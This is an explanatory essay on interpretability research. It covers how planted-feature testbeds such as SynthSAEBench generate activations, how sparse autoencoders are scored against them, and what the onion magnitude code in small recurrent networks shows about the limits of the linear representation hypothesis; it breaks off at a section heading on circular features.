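# Nonlinear and non-additive representations, and what planted-feature testbeds cannot test

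## How planted-feature testbeds generate activations, and what the formula assumes

A planted-feature testbed is an artificial dataset or small artificial model whose internal features are known because a researcher put them there. Such testbeds are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals. Researchers can use them to check whether a method finds the known features before trusting it to find features in a real language model.

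At any one point in its computation, say after the tenth layer at the fifth word of a sentence, a language model holds a long list of numbers called an activation. An activation with 768 entries is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, for instance that the text is a question or that it is about dogs, though definitions vary. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure in a network's internals or to change by intervening there. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function that gives each text a number, so a feature exists whether or not any model represents it.

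The linear representation hypothesis, in its loosest form, is the simplest guess about how a network stores features. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the network records the feature by moving the activation along that direction. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a model that can write about almost anything presumably needs far more features than that. But the space has room for vastly more directions that are nearly at right angles. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. It works as long as few features are active at a time, because each active feature adds a small error to the readings of the others, and these errors add up.

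Under superposition no single entry of an activation stands for one thing, which makes the raw numbers hard to interpret. The usual tool for undoing it is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write its two halves as

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

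â = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation a by a matrix and applies σ, a function that sets weak responses to zero. The result, f, has one number per dictionary entry, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero number by its entry's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds the results to get the reconstruction â. Training reduces the squared error between a and â while keeping f sparse, either with a penalty or by allowing only a set number of nonzero values. A latent is a dictionary entry together with its number in f, and researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a feature of the network under study.

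Nobody can check that hope directly on a language model, because training produces weights without any list of the features they represent. Even the number of features is a guess. Olah (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, described a sparse autoencoder with 13 million features that had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, although the model itself, Claude, could answer questions about street intersections and small coffee shops. He inferred that at least a hundred times as many features were missing. A post subtitled *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* states that, as far as its writer knows, every feature that anyone can definitively call a true unit of computation comes from a toy model trained on an algorithmic task. Researchers therefore score sparse autoencoders on language models by proxies such as reconstruction error or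 usefulness in some later task. The documentation for Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* describes these proxies as so noisy that it is hard to tell a better design from one that is merely different. Planting the features removes this problem, but researchers must then decide what a feature looks like.

### The SynthSAEBench generator

SynthSAEBench is the largest standardised attempt so far to make planted data resemble real activations. Its standard configuration has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active in any one sample. A program generates each activation from random draws in five steps, without using a language model.

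The program first generates the directions, which stay the same for every sample. For each feature i, it draws 768 random numbers from a normal distribution and scales the resulting vector to length 1, which gives d_i. A hundred steps of gradient descent then push the directions apart where they overlap by chance. The standard measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is their dot product. It is 0 when the vectors are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. After the adjustment, each feature still has an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap to about the same degree in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model.

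Next the program determines which features fire. Each feature has a target probability p_i, ranging from 0.4 for the most frequent to 0.0005 for the rarest along a power law like the one word frequencies follow. For every sample, the program draws one normally distributed number for each of the 16,384 features, and a feature fires if its number exceeds the threshold Φ⁻¹(1 − p_i), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold is about 0.25 for a feature that should fire in 40% of samples and about 3.3 for one that should fire once in two thousand. The draws are correlated because each one combines 25 random factors shared by all features with noise of its own, so features that depend heavily on the same factors tend to fire together. With the standard settings, the correlations between two features' draws are weak, around 0.05 and either positive or negative.

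A feature that fires then gets a strength, or coefficient:

c_i = max(0, μ_i + σ_i ε), with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution

The mean μ_i ranges from 5.0 for frequent features to 4.0 for rare ones, and the spread σ_i varies by feature. Features that do not fire have c_i = 0.

Hierarchy comes after that. A golden retriever is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal, and the benchmark imitates this with 128 trees in which every node has four children, down to three levels below the root. That makes 85 features per tree and 10,880 in all; the other 5,504 stand alone. The program goes through each tree and sets a child's coefficient to zero wherever its parent is inactive. If several children of one parent are still active, it keeps one at random and sets the rest to zero, since one animal cannot be both a dog and a bird. Finally it rescales the survivors by the strength of the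 parent:

c_child ← c_child × c_parent / (mean strength of the parent)

Gating and exclusion would make the children rarer than intended, so the program raises their initial firing probabilities to compensate.

At this point there is a list of 16,384 coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and the activation follows from it in one line:

a = Σ c_i d_i + b

The testbed multiplies each feature's direction by its coefficient, sums the results, and adds a constant vector b of length 0.5. The designers set the average activation length to 28 to match layer 10 of Pythia-160m, a small research language model.

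Everything that makes the testbed more realistic changes the coefficients before they enter that sum. Correlation alters which coefficients are non-zero together, the trees set some of them to zero, and parent scaling multiplies some of them by a number. None of this changes a direction d_i or adds a new kind of term to the sum. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso implement the hierarchy as a function that takes the vector of coefficients and returns another vector of coefficients. However complicated that function became, the activation would still be a weighted sum of the same 16,384 directions.

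An example with two features in two dimensions shows this. Let "dog" have the direction d_1 = (1, 0) and "golden retriever" the direction d_2 = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6, which is far higher than is typical in the benchmark but makes the example easier to follow. Let b be zero and the mean strength of "dog" be 5.

- A text about a dog of no particular breed, with "dog" at strength 5, gives a = (5, 0).
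- If "golden retriever" also fires, at strength 4, then a = 5 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7.4, 3.2).
- If "golden retriever" passes its threshold and "dog" does not, the gate sets the retriever's coefficient to zero and a = (0, 0).
- If "dog" fires at 6 instead of 5, parent scaling turns the retriever's 4 into 4 × 6/5 = 4.8, and a = 6 × (1, 0) + 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (8.88, 3.84).

Subtracting the dog's contribution from the two activations that contain a retriever leaves (2.4, 3.2) in the first and (2.88, 3.84) in the second. The second vector is 1.2 times as long and points in the same direction. Parent scaling is in a sense an interaction between coefficients, because the retriever's coefficient depends on the dog's. But once the retriever's coefficient is set at 4.8, the retriever adds 4.8 × d_2 regardless of what else is active. An interaction in the activation itself would add a vector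 e that appears only when both features are present: a = c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + e. No setting of the benchmark's correlation or hierarchy produces this extra vector.

Using random directions is another, separate simplification. The 2024 paper *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* tested artificial vectors that were sparse sums drawn from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at once. On these vectors, a diagnostic for sparse-autoencoder error gave a parabola where theory predicted a straight line, although it had behaved as expected on more realistic synthetic vectors. The sum was perfectly linear, so the likely cause was the arrangement of the directions, which need not be random in a trained network.

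In an older kind of testbed, training determines how the features are arranged. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume, Olsson and colleagues, 2022) planted sparse features as the entries of an input vector x and trained a small network to compress x into fewer dimensions and recover it. The network learns a direction for each feature, and in some solutions these directions point to the corners of a pentagon or a tetrahedron. SynthSAEBench fixes the directions in advance, so unlike toy models, it can't be used to study how training arranges features. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear, though, how much of what they saw would carry over to real networks. The toy model's compressed layer is W x, the sum of the columns of W, each multiplied by a feature's value. Its architecture therefore makes its activations a weighted sum of fixed directions, as in SynthSAEBench.

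### Scoring against the answer key

Work with planted features often uses three scores. The first, explained variance, is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces, 1 − E‖a − â‖² / Var(a). A perfect reconstruction scores 1.0. Computing it doesn't require knowing the true features, so it applies equally well to a real model.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs learned directions with planted ones, one to one, to maximize total similarity, and reports the average absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. When the dictionary is smaller than the set of planted features, the average covers only as many pairs as there are latents. This is the normal case here, since Decode Research recommends 4,096 latents for the 16,384 features. It believes that sparse autoencoders for language models also have fewer latents than there are true features, though the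 number of true features is unknown.

The F1 score instead measures how well a latent's firing matches a feature's presence. Each latent is treated as a yes-or-no detector for the planted feature whose direction it most resembles. Precision is the share of the latent's firings where the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances where the latent fires. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and the benchmark averages it over all latents. Suppose a feature is active in 100 samples and its latent fires in 80, 60 of them correctly. Precision is then 0.75, recall 0.6 and F1 about 0.67.

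Explained variance, F1 and MCC can differ even in the two-dimensional example. A sparse autoencoder whose two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds every activation exactly, so its explained variance is 1.0. Its F1 is also 1.0, because the first latent fires exactly when there is a dog and the second exactly when there is a retriever. But (0, 1) has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with the true retriever direction, so the MCC is 0.9. The dog latent can also have the wrong strength, giving 7.4 for a retriever with "dog" at strength 5. This error doesn't affect F1, which counts only whether a latent fires.

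*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a larger experiment on a simpler testbed, in which features fire independently. Three of the four designs tested reached 71% explained variance but recovered only 7–9% of the planted features. Recovery scores can also be perfect when explained variance is not. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes an artificial "oracle" for SynthSAEBench whose decoder consists of the first 4,096 planted directions and whose encoder returns their exact strengths. Its MCC and F1 are 1.0 by construction, but its explained variance must be below 1.0 because it has no latents for the other 12,288 features, which also contribute to the activations.

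MCC and F1 only make sense if each feature has one planted direction to compare with and is definitely either on or off. The ground truth therefore has the same structure as the generating formula and leaves out anything that doesn't fit it.

### Four assumptions

The formula, together with the way researchers use it, rests on four assumptions about how a network represents things.

1. Each feature has one fixed direction. "Dog" pushes the activation the same way in a veterinary bill as in a nursery rhyme.
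2. Each feature takes up a single dimension, and size along it means strength. A coefficient of 5 stands for more of what a coefficient of 4 stands for, never for something else.
3. Features add. What a feature of a given strength contributes does not depend on which other features are present.
4. A linear map can read each feature's value back out of the activation, with a threshold where the feature is a matter of yes or no.

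*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) had already put the linear representation hypothesis in the same form as SynthSAEBench, with a layer as a weighted sum of feature vectors. Linear readout differs from the other items in the list because the sum does not guarantee it. Garg and colleagues distinguish it from linear generation (their term is linear representation), which means that the activation is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Linear readout, or linear accessibility, means that every feature has a probe vector whose dot product with the activation returns the feature's value to within a small error.

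The earlier activation (7.4, 3.2) combines "dog" at 5 and "golden retriever" at 4. Its dot product with the dog direction is 7.4, which is 2.4 too high because the retriever's direction overlaps with the dog's. The probe vector (1, −0.75) recovers the correct value of 5 (7.4 − 0.75 × 3.2) because it is at right angles to the retriever's direction. Likewise, (0, 1.25) is at right angles to the dog direction and recovers the retriever's 4. As Garg and colleagues point out, a probe has to avoid the directions of the other features, but those directions may overlap quite heavily with each other.

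Adding a third feature, "cat", with the direction (0, 1) makes linear readout impossible, even though the activations are still generated linearly. A probe for the retriever would have to give zero on both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only the vector (0, 0) does so. If only one of the three features is active at a time, the angle of the activation still shows which one it is and the length shows how strongly it is active, but reading an angle is not a linear operation.

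Garg and colleagues work out how many dimensions a network needs for its features to be read linearly. Suppose it has m features, at most k of them active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, the number of dimensions needed to recover the features grows like k log(m/k), a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If the readout has to be linear, the requirement is nearly quadratic in k: dimensions on the order of k² log m are enough, and (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed with unrestricted decoding and nearly quadruples them with a linear readout. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe does not change this much. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is such a probe, a linear map followed by a threshold, and its decoder sums feature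 directions, as the testbed does to generate activations. A sparse autoencoder therefore assumes both that activations are sums of feature directions and that the features can be read linearly. Both assumptions come close to holding in SynthSAEBench, since logistic regression reads the 4,096 most frequent features with a mean F1 of 0.974.

A linear probe can also recover a feature that was generated nonlinearly. Suppose a two-dimensional activation (c, c²) encodes one feature of strength c. A probe that reads the first entry recovers c perfectly, yet the activation is not a fixed direction scaled by c, because doubling c quadruples the second entry. A successful linear probe is therefore weak evidence for the formula. It is also weak evidence about how the network works. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a feature becomes linearly decodable from whether later computation uses it, and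 only an intervention, in which a researcher changes the activation and observes the output, provides evidence about use.

### What "linear" means

The hypothesis is also ambiguous in a way that affects how damaging a counterexample would be. Engels, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) observed in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that it has historically combined two claims, that every feature is one-dimensional and that a model's state is a sparse sum of its features. Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, conceded that its definition had treated the two as one, and proposed keeping the word "linear" for the mathematical property alone. In his sense, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and a feature becomes more intense by scaling, moving further from zero along the same line.

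A feature with several dimensions can meet both conditions of Olah's definition. For example, the days of the week could be seven points on a circle around the origin, in a plane of their own. The vector's angle would represent the day, its length would represent how strongly that day is present, and the vector would add to the rest of the activation. This is a linear representation by Olah's definition, but it does not fit the second assumption, because the feature takes up two dimensions and no single coefficient captures which day it is. The definition does exclude a feature whose meaning changes as its vector gets longer.

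Olah thought that most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, whereas a failure of addition or scaling would mean going "back to the drawing board". He also considered a third condition, approximate linear readability, but was unsure whether it belonged in the definition. These were informal notes, and he did not expect the definitions to last. The distinction is still useful for weighing evidence, because a curved feature can contradict SynthSAEBench's formula while being linear in Olah's sense.

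*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis by how many features must be linear. The weak version holds that some or many of the features a network uses are directions in activation space, and the strong version holds that all of them are. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong version much more speculative, and argued that finding many linear features does little to show that there are no other kinds. In a later review of the post, he wrote that he should have been more confident. His main target there was the combined view that every feature is a direction and every direction has a meaning that people can understand on its own. He was sceptical but less severe about the simpler claim that directions are the network's main internal format.

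The weak form is flawed too, because almost nothing could refute it. Lee and colleagues note that its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some" features. They would prefer each claim to specify the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data. Under that rule, a direction for sentiment in one model is not evidence about how that model, or any other, stores dates.

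SynthSAEBench assumes the one-dimensional version of the strong form. Each of its 16,384 features is a single direction, and activations contain only these features and a constant. The paper presents this as a minimum test, because a method that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to work under worse ones. Assuming that the planted data resembles a language model's activations is a larger step, and the many linear features that researchers have found do not justify it, because they support only the weak form.

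## Magnitude codes in recurrent networks

A network can break the second assumption, that size along a direction means strength, by using size to record something else. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat short sequences and found that the smallest ones do this. In these networks, a token's vector points roughly the same way wherever the token stood in the sequence, and the vector's length gives the token's position. They call this an onion representation, because the tokens are stored in layers of decreasing size, and the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. In the idealised form of this code, though, the stored vector is still a sum of fixed vectors, so it departs less from the linear formula than the paper's title suggests.

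### The task and the gates

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one token (here, one symbol) at a time and keeps a single vector, the hidden state, as its memory. At each step it computes a new state from the old state and the next token. After the last token, the state has to hold everything the network will need later.

In the repeat task, the network receives between one and nine random tokens from a set of 30, followed by a special token that marks the end of the input. It must then output them in the same order. Each token it outputs becomes its next input, and this feedback matters a great deal. Csordás and colleagues generated a million training sequences and trained five networks of each size, with hidden states of 48, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 numbers.

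An answer counts as correct only if every token is right. Networks of size 48 score 0.95, those of size 64 score 0.97, and all larger ones score 1.00. The 5,000 test sequences had to be absent from the training data. Only 27,930 sequences of three tokens or fewer exist, and a million random draws would include nearly all of them, so almost every test sequence must have at least four tokens.

The networks are built from gated recurrent units (GRUs). At each step, a GRU computes a candidate vector u_t from the new token and the previous state, and mixes it into the state:

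h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The update gate z_t has one number between 0 and 1 for each entry, or channel, of the state. A value of 1 overwrites the channel with the candidate, and a value of 0 leaves it unchanged. The network computes z_t at every step from the token and the state, and a separate reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate.

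The update gates determine how much of each token remains in the final state. A candidate enters the state with weight z, and every later step multiplies it by that step's 1 − z. If the gate stays at 0.5 for three tokens, their final weights are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the newest token has the largest weight. If the gate instead falls from 1 to 0.29 to 0.10, the weights are about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. The oldest token then has the largest weight, and each later token has roughly 0.4 times the weight of the one before it. A network can therefore give every position its own scale by closing its gates gradually.

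### A subspace for each position, or for each pair

Csordás and colleagues first hypothesized that each position in the sequence has its own subspace of the hidden state, as the linear representation hypothesis suggests. A subspace is a set of directions within the whole space, as a plane is within a room. If the second position has its own subspace, replacing that part of one hidden state with the same part of another should change only the second token the network outputs.

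Suppose the desired output is d, a, b, c. The researchers run the network once on x, a, y, c and once on d, w, b, v. They take the final state of the first run, replace its parts for positions one and three with those from the second run, and let the network decode the result. The intervention succeeds if the output is exactly d, a, b, c. In each trial, the researchers swap each position with 50% probability.

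Nobody knows beforehand where such subspaces lie, so the method searches for them with a variant of distributed alignment search. This variant learns a rotation of the state's axes and assigns each rotated axis to one position or to none. Unassigned axes can hold other information, such as the sequence's length. Training adjusts the rotation and the assignment to make the swaps work as well as possible, while the GRU's weights stay frozen.

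The swaps work in practically every trial at size 1,024 and in 91% of trials at size 512. The success rate drops to 18% at size 256, 1% at size 128 and zero below that. The paper's introduction counts size 128 among the networks with a subspace for each position, but the 1% success rate at that size does not support this.

The second hypothesis was that the networks store pairs of neighbouring tokens. The sequence d, a, b, c would be stored as the pairs (d, a), (a, b) and (b, c), each in its own subspace. Such a code suits a network that receives its own output as input, because after outputting a, it can find the pair that begins with a and output b. The code alone would fail for sequences in which a token occurs twice, so the networks would need another mechanism for those. To test the hypothesis, the researchers swapped one token at a time by replacing the two pairs that contain it. This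 worked in 97% of trials at size 256, 54% at size 128, and only 1% at sizes 64 and 48.

A failed search could mean that the method is too weak for small networks rather than that no subspaces exist. Csordás and colleagues checked this with GRUs of the same sizes but without feedback during decoding, and the pair intervention succeeded in 95% of trials at size 64. The search can therefore find linear subspaces in 64 dimensions, although it might still miss some linear codes.

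### The onion

Neither hypothesis explained how the smallest networks solved the task. Csordás and colleagues then looked at the update gates. In a network of size 1,024, individual channels shut sharply at different positions, and each then keeps the last token it let in. In a network of size 64, all channels close gradually and together as the sequence goes on, like the gate in the earlier example. This pattern led them to a third hypothesis, that position determines scale.

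They also built a toy model with this code in its purest form. It adds the first token's vector to the memory at scale 1, the second at 0.4, the third at 0.16, and so on, multiplying by 0.4 each time. Let a and b be two tokens whose vectors have length 1 and stand at right angles. The sequence a, b, a then gives

h = 1 × a + 0.4 × b + 0.16 × a = 1.16a + 0.4b

The two occurrences of a have merged into one number, yet the order is still recoverable:

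1. The larger component is a (1.16 against 0.4), so the model outputs a. It receives this a as its next input and subtracts it at scale 1, which leaves 0.16a + 0.4b.
2. Now b is larger. The model outputs b and subtracts it at scale 0.4, which leaves 0.16a.
3. Only a remains. The model outputs it and subtracts it at scale 0.16, which leaves nothing.

This works because the later tokens can never outweigh the current one. Even if the sequence never ended, their scales would add up to 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …, which is two thirds of the current token's scale. A factor above 0.5 would lose this guarantee. The researchers fixed the factor at 0.4 and trained five toy models to learn only the token vectors and the output layer. All five reached perfect accuracy.

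Whether a trained GRU does something similar is a question for an intervention. To replace one token with another at position j, Csordás and colleagues added a scaled difference of two vectors to the final state:

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (E[new] − E[old]), with s_j = g γ^j + β j + b

E holds one vector per token. The researchers trained these vectors for this purpose, and they differ from the network's own input vectors. The scale s_j depends only on the position. Its four parameters g, γ, β and b each have one value per channel, and the powers of γ supply the exponential decay. A token has the same vector in E at every position, so position can enter only through s_j. At size 64, the scheme has 2,176 learned numbers, whereas a separate vector for every combination of token and position would need 17,280.

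| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace per token pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The columns give the hidden state size, and the entries give the share of successful trials, averaged over five networks. At size 64, the onion intervention succeeds in 87% of trials. This is about ten points below the practical ceiling, since the unmodified network gets only 97% of sequences right.

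The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the position intervention changes about half the tokens at once and the other two change only one. This difference cannot explain the result at size 64. If four independent replacements each worked 87% of the time, all four would work in 57% of trials, but the position intervention never succeeded. The pair intervention, which changes only one token, succeeded 1% of the time.

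As a control, the researchers fixed γ and β at 1, and the accuracy of the onion intervention fell to 21%. Under their formula, the scale still changes by 1 from each position to the next at these values, so the control removes the learned exponential decay but leaves some dependence on position. The drop is good evidence that the decay matters, but a control with one constant scale for all positions would have isolated the effect of position more cleanly.

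### What probes recover

Csordás and colleagues also trained probes to recover the sequence from the final state. The linear probe maps the state to scores for all 30 tokens at all nine positions in one step. On the GRUs of size 64, the linear probe scores 0.01 and a small neural network probe scores 0.04.

These figures almost certainly refer to whole sequences, as the task scores do. The paper doesn't state this for the probes, but guessing single tokens at random would give 1 in 30, or 0.03, and a trained linear probe should not do worse than that. With whole-sequence scoring, a probe could read the first token of every sequence correctly and still score close to zero. Under the toy code, the first token should be the easiest to read.

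A probe built for the onion scores 0.97 on the same states. It predicts the dominant token with a small two-layer network, subtracts that token's learned vector at the scale for its position, and repeats until it reaches the end. The network normalises its inputs, so it still works as the remainder shrinks. A fresh GRU that receives its own outputs as feedback scores 0.98, while one without feedback scores only 0.25. At size 1,024, even the linear probe reaches 0.99.

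Size 128 falls between these extremes, with 0.31 for the linear probe and 0.55 for the small neural network. The pair intervention also worked about half the time at that size. The change from onion to linear subspaces therefore looks gradual, or at least has no sharp boundary among the sizes tested.

Csordás and colleagues overgeneralize when they conclude that a decoder without feedback cannot decode an onion representation. The onion probe's only inputs are the state and its own earlier guesses, so a feedforward network with enough layers could carry out the same steps. Their experiments show that the particular probes they trained without feedback failed, but a probe's failure does not prove that the information is absent.

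### A sum that no linear probe can read

The example of a, b, a shows which of the four assumptions the code breaks. Take the features to be "a in first place", "a in second place", "a in third place", and the same for b. Each feature is either present or absent, and adds a fixed vector when present. The three features of a add a, 0.4a and 0.16a. The stored vector is the sum of these contributions, and no contribution depends on what else is in the sequence, so linear generation and additivity both hold exactly.

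Linear readout does not. With two possible tokens there are eight sequences of length three, and each gives a different amount of a and b:

| Sequence | Amount of a | Amount of b | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a, a | 1.56 | 0 | a |
| a, a, b | 1.40 | 0.16 | b |
| a, b, a | 1.16 | 0.40 | a |
| a, b, b | 1.00 | 0.56 | b |
| b, a, a | 0.56 | 1.00 | a |
| b, a, b | 0.40 | 1.16 | b |
| b, b, a | 0.16 | 1.40 | a |
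| b, b, b | 0 | 1.56 | b |

The two amounts always add up to 1.56, so the eight states lie on a line, and any linear probe with a threshold cuts that line at one point. For the first token, a cut between 1.00 and 0.56 gets all eight cases right. For the second token, the best cut gets six right. For the third token, the correct answers alternate down the table, and no cut gets more than five right. A cut below the first row reaches five by giving "a" for one sequence and "b" for the other seven.

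Reading the third token from this line is like telling whether a whole number is odd from its size. The last digit changes the number in a regular way, but the earlier digits change it far more. A linear fit without a threshold has the same problem. Across the eight sequences, it explains 84% of the variation in the first token, 13% in the second and 2% in the third.

*Where Should a Gate Look?* (2026) uses similar reasoning in a proof about state-space models, a newer family of recurrent architectures. The proof shows that one final state lies on the line between two others that call for a different answer, so no threshold can separate it from them. In the table, the state for a, a, b lies between those for a, a, a and a, b, a in the same way. The proof concerns what certain models can compute and does not show that trained state-space models use an onion code.

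As in the earlier "cat" example, a nonlinear decoder succeeds here where a linear one fails. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two features share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained. Rarity helps there because the two features seldom occur together. In the onion, every position of the sequence is occupied at once, and the decoder can separate the tokens because they differ in scale.

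Whether the onion refutes the strong linear representation hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is defined. Csordás and colleagues present it as a counterexample because the positions do not have separate subspaces and any one direction cuts across several layers. They also have a case under Olah's definition, since lengthening a token's vector moves the token to an earlier position instead of making it more intense. Garg and colleagues list the onion study among works that propose other representation hypotheses. However, the idealised code meets their condition for linear generation and fails only their condition for linear readout.

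The formula that planted-feature testbeds use, a = Σ c_i d_i + b, can produce an onion. If a researcher gave three features the same direction and strengths of 1, 0.4 and 0.16, the generator would produce the toy code without any new kind of term. SynthSAEBench rules this out by giving every feature its own direction. Even if it allowed shared directions, a score that matches learned directions to planted ones would not distinguish the three features.

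The onion intervention also suggests that the trained networks combine tokens additively. It adds a vector that depends only on the position, the old token and the new one. This edit works 87% of the time across random sequences, which it would not do if a token's contribution depended strongly on its neighbours. The remaining failures may come from some interaction between tokens or from errors in the learned scales.

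In the trained networks, unlike the toy code, a token's vectors at different positions are only roughly parallel, because the intervention has a separate scale for each channel. Suppose two channels decay by factors of 0.4 and 0.6. A token with the vector (1, 1) in the first position then has (0.16, 0.36) in the third, and the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.93. A linear probe could use these differences in direction, so the proof that no threshold can succeed applies strictly only to the toy code. For the GRUs of size 64, the evidence that a linear probe fails is its score of 0.01.

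### How far the result reaches

The onion intervention alone cannot establish that a network uses an onion, because it also succeeds in 94% of trials at size 1,024, where swapping linear subspaces succeeds essentially every time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the separate scale for each channel explains this. All their networks start with open gates and close them as the sequence proceeds, and channels that decay at different rates can together approximate the sharp closing in the large networks well enough to pass the test. The case for an onion at size 64 therefore rests on three results together: the onion intervention works, both subspace interventions fail, and only probes that peel can decode the state.

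The researchers attribute the onion to the limited number of dimensions available. A network with a separate direction for every combination of token and position would have to distinguish 30 × 9 = 270 directions (the paper gives 300) in 64 dimensions. An onion needs only 30 directions and a range of scales.

An experiment in the same paper complicates this explanation. It trained GRUs that receive only blank tokens while decoding, so they get no feedback about what they have just output. At size 64, these networks solve the task perfectly, slightly better than those with feedback, using linear subspaces for token pairs. Without feedback, the linear probe's score rises from 0.01 to 0.89, and the onion intervention's falls from 0.87 to 0.41. Sixty-four dimensions are therefore enough for a linear code. Limited space may still favor an onion code, but the network also needs feedback, which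 supplies the token to subtract at each step. At size 48, the networks without feedback no longer solve the task well, so the case for limited space as the explanation is stronger at that size.

The onion code also suits this task unusually well, because repeating a sequence means retrieving its tokens in order, starting with the first, and the code makes them available in that order. Csordás and colleagues note that it would work equally well for reading a sequence backwards but cannot give access to arbitrary positions. To retrieve the fifth token, for example, a network would first have to remove the four before it. Csordás and colleagues consider it unclear whether such codes are useful in models trained on more complex, real-world tasks.

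Numerical precision sets another limit. With a factor of 0.4, the ninth token has a scale of about 0.0007. The networks also learned onions in bf16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 1 and 2 come in steps of about 0.008. In a single channel with a value in that range, the ninth token's contribution would be lost to rounding. Csordás and colleagues think that redundant copies across many channels may compensate for this, but they leave open how much such codes can store. A slower decay than the toy model's would also help.

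It is uncertain whether these results apply to language models. Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs. They suspect that onions also arise in other gated recurrent networks, and they see reasons to expect them in transformers (the architecture behind most language models) and state-space models, but they did not test either. The onion disappears as their networks grow, so it may be irrelevant to models thousands of times larger. However, they argue that a large language model may be under similar pressure because it has to fit an enormous number of features into a comparatively small activation.

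That pressure is real but not quite the same, because a transformer can attend to its activations for earlier tokens and so doesn't need to pack a whole sequence into one vector to repeat it. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, make the related point that memory constrains transformers less than recurrent networks. State-space models carry a fixed-size state from token to token, so they would be the more natural place to look for an onion.

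Later summaries have sometimes overstated the finding. The onion study contains no experiments on LLMs, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes it as covering "reduced-scale LLMs" as well as recurrent networks.

Csordás and colleagues presented their work at the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2024. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or extended the experiment to another architecture. The survey by Lee and colleagues, which catalogues evidence for and against linear representations, lists this GRU study as its only example of an onion representation.

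In the closest later work, Sharma and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to reproduce each input after a fixed delay. In their networks with linear recurrence, every step shrinks and rotates an input's vector, so old inputs spiral towards zero. The vector's size changes with age, as in the onion, but so does its direction, and the oldest input has the smallest vector rather than the largest. Sharma and colleagues assume that features are directions, and their networks receive no feedback from their own outputs, so the experiment does not test for an onion. Its results fit those from the GRUs without feedback, in which no onion appeared either.

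Two other studies of recurrent memory are less closely related to magnitude codes. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) describes a network that copies a stored sequence several times. Applying a linear map plus a constant to its state makes it stop one copy early without changing the tokens it copies. This edit changes how many copies remain but doesn't show how the network stores the order of the tokens. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) reports that networks trained to remember a sequence of inputs arrange their states on a torus-shaped surface, which is nonlinear in a different way from a magnitude code.

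## Features that lie on circles and curved surfaces

The onion code departs from the second assumption by using a vector's length to represent position in a sequence. A curved feature departs from it by occupying two or more dimensions, with its value depending on where in those dimensions the activation lies. Length can still represent the feature's strength. Researchers call the curve or surface that holds a feature's values a feature manifold. They have found feature manifolds in language models of several families, but have found the onion code only in small recurrent networks.

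### Why a circle needs a plane

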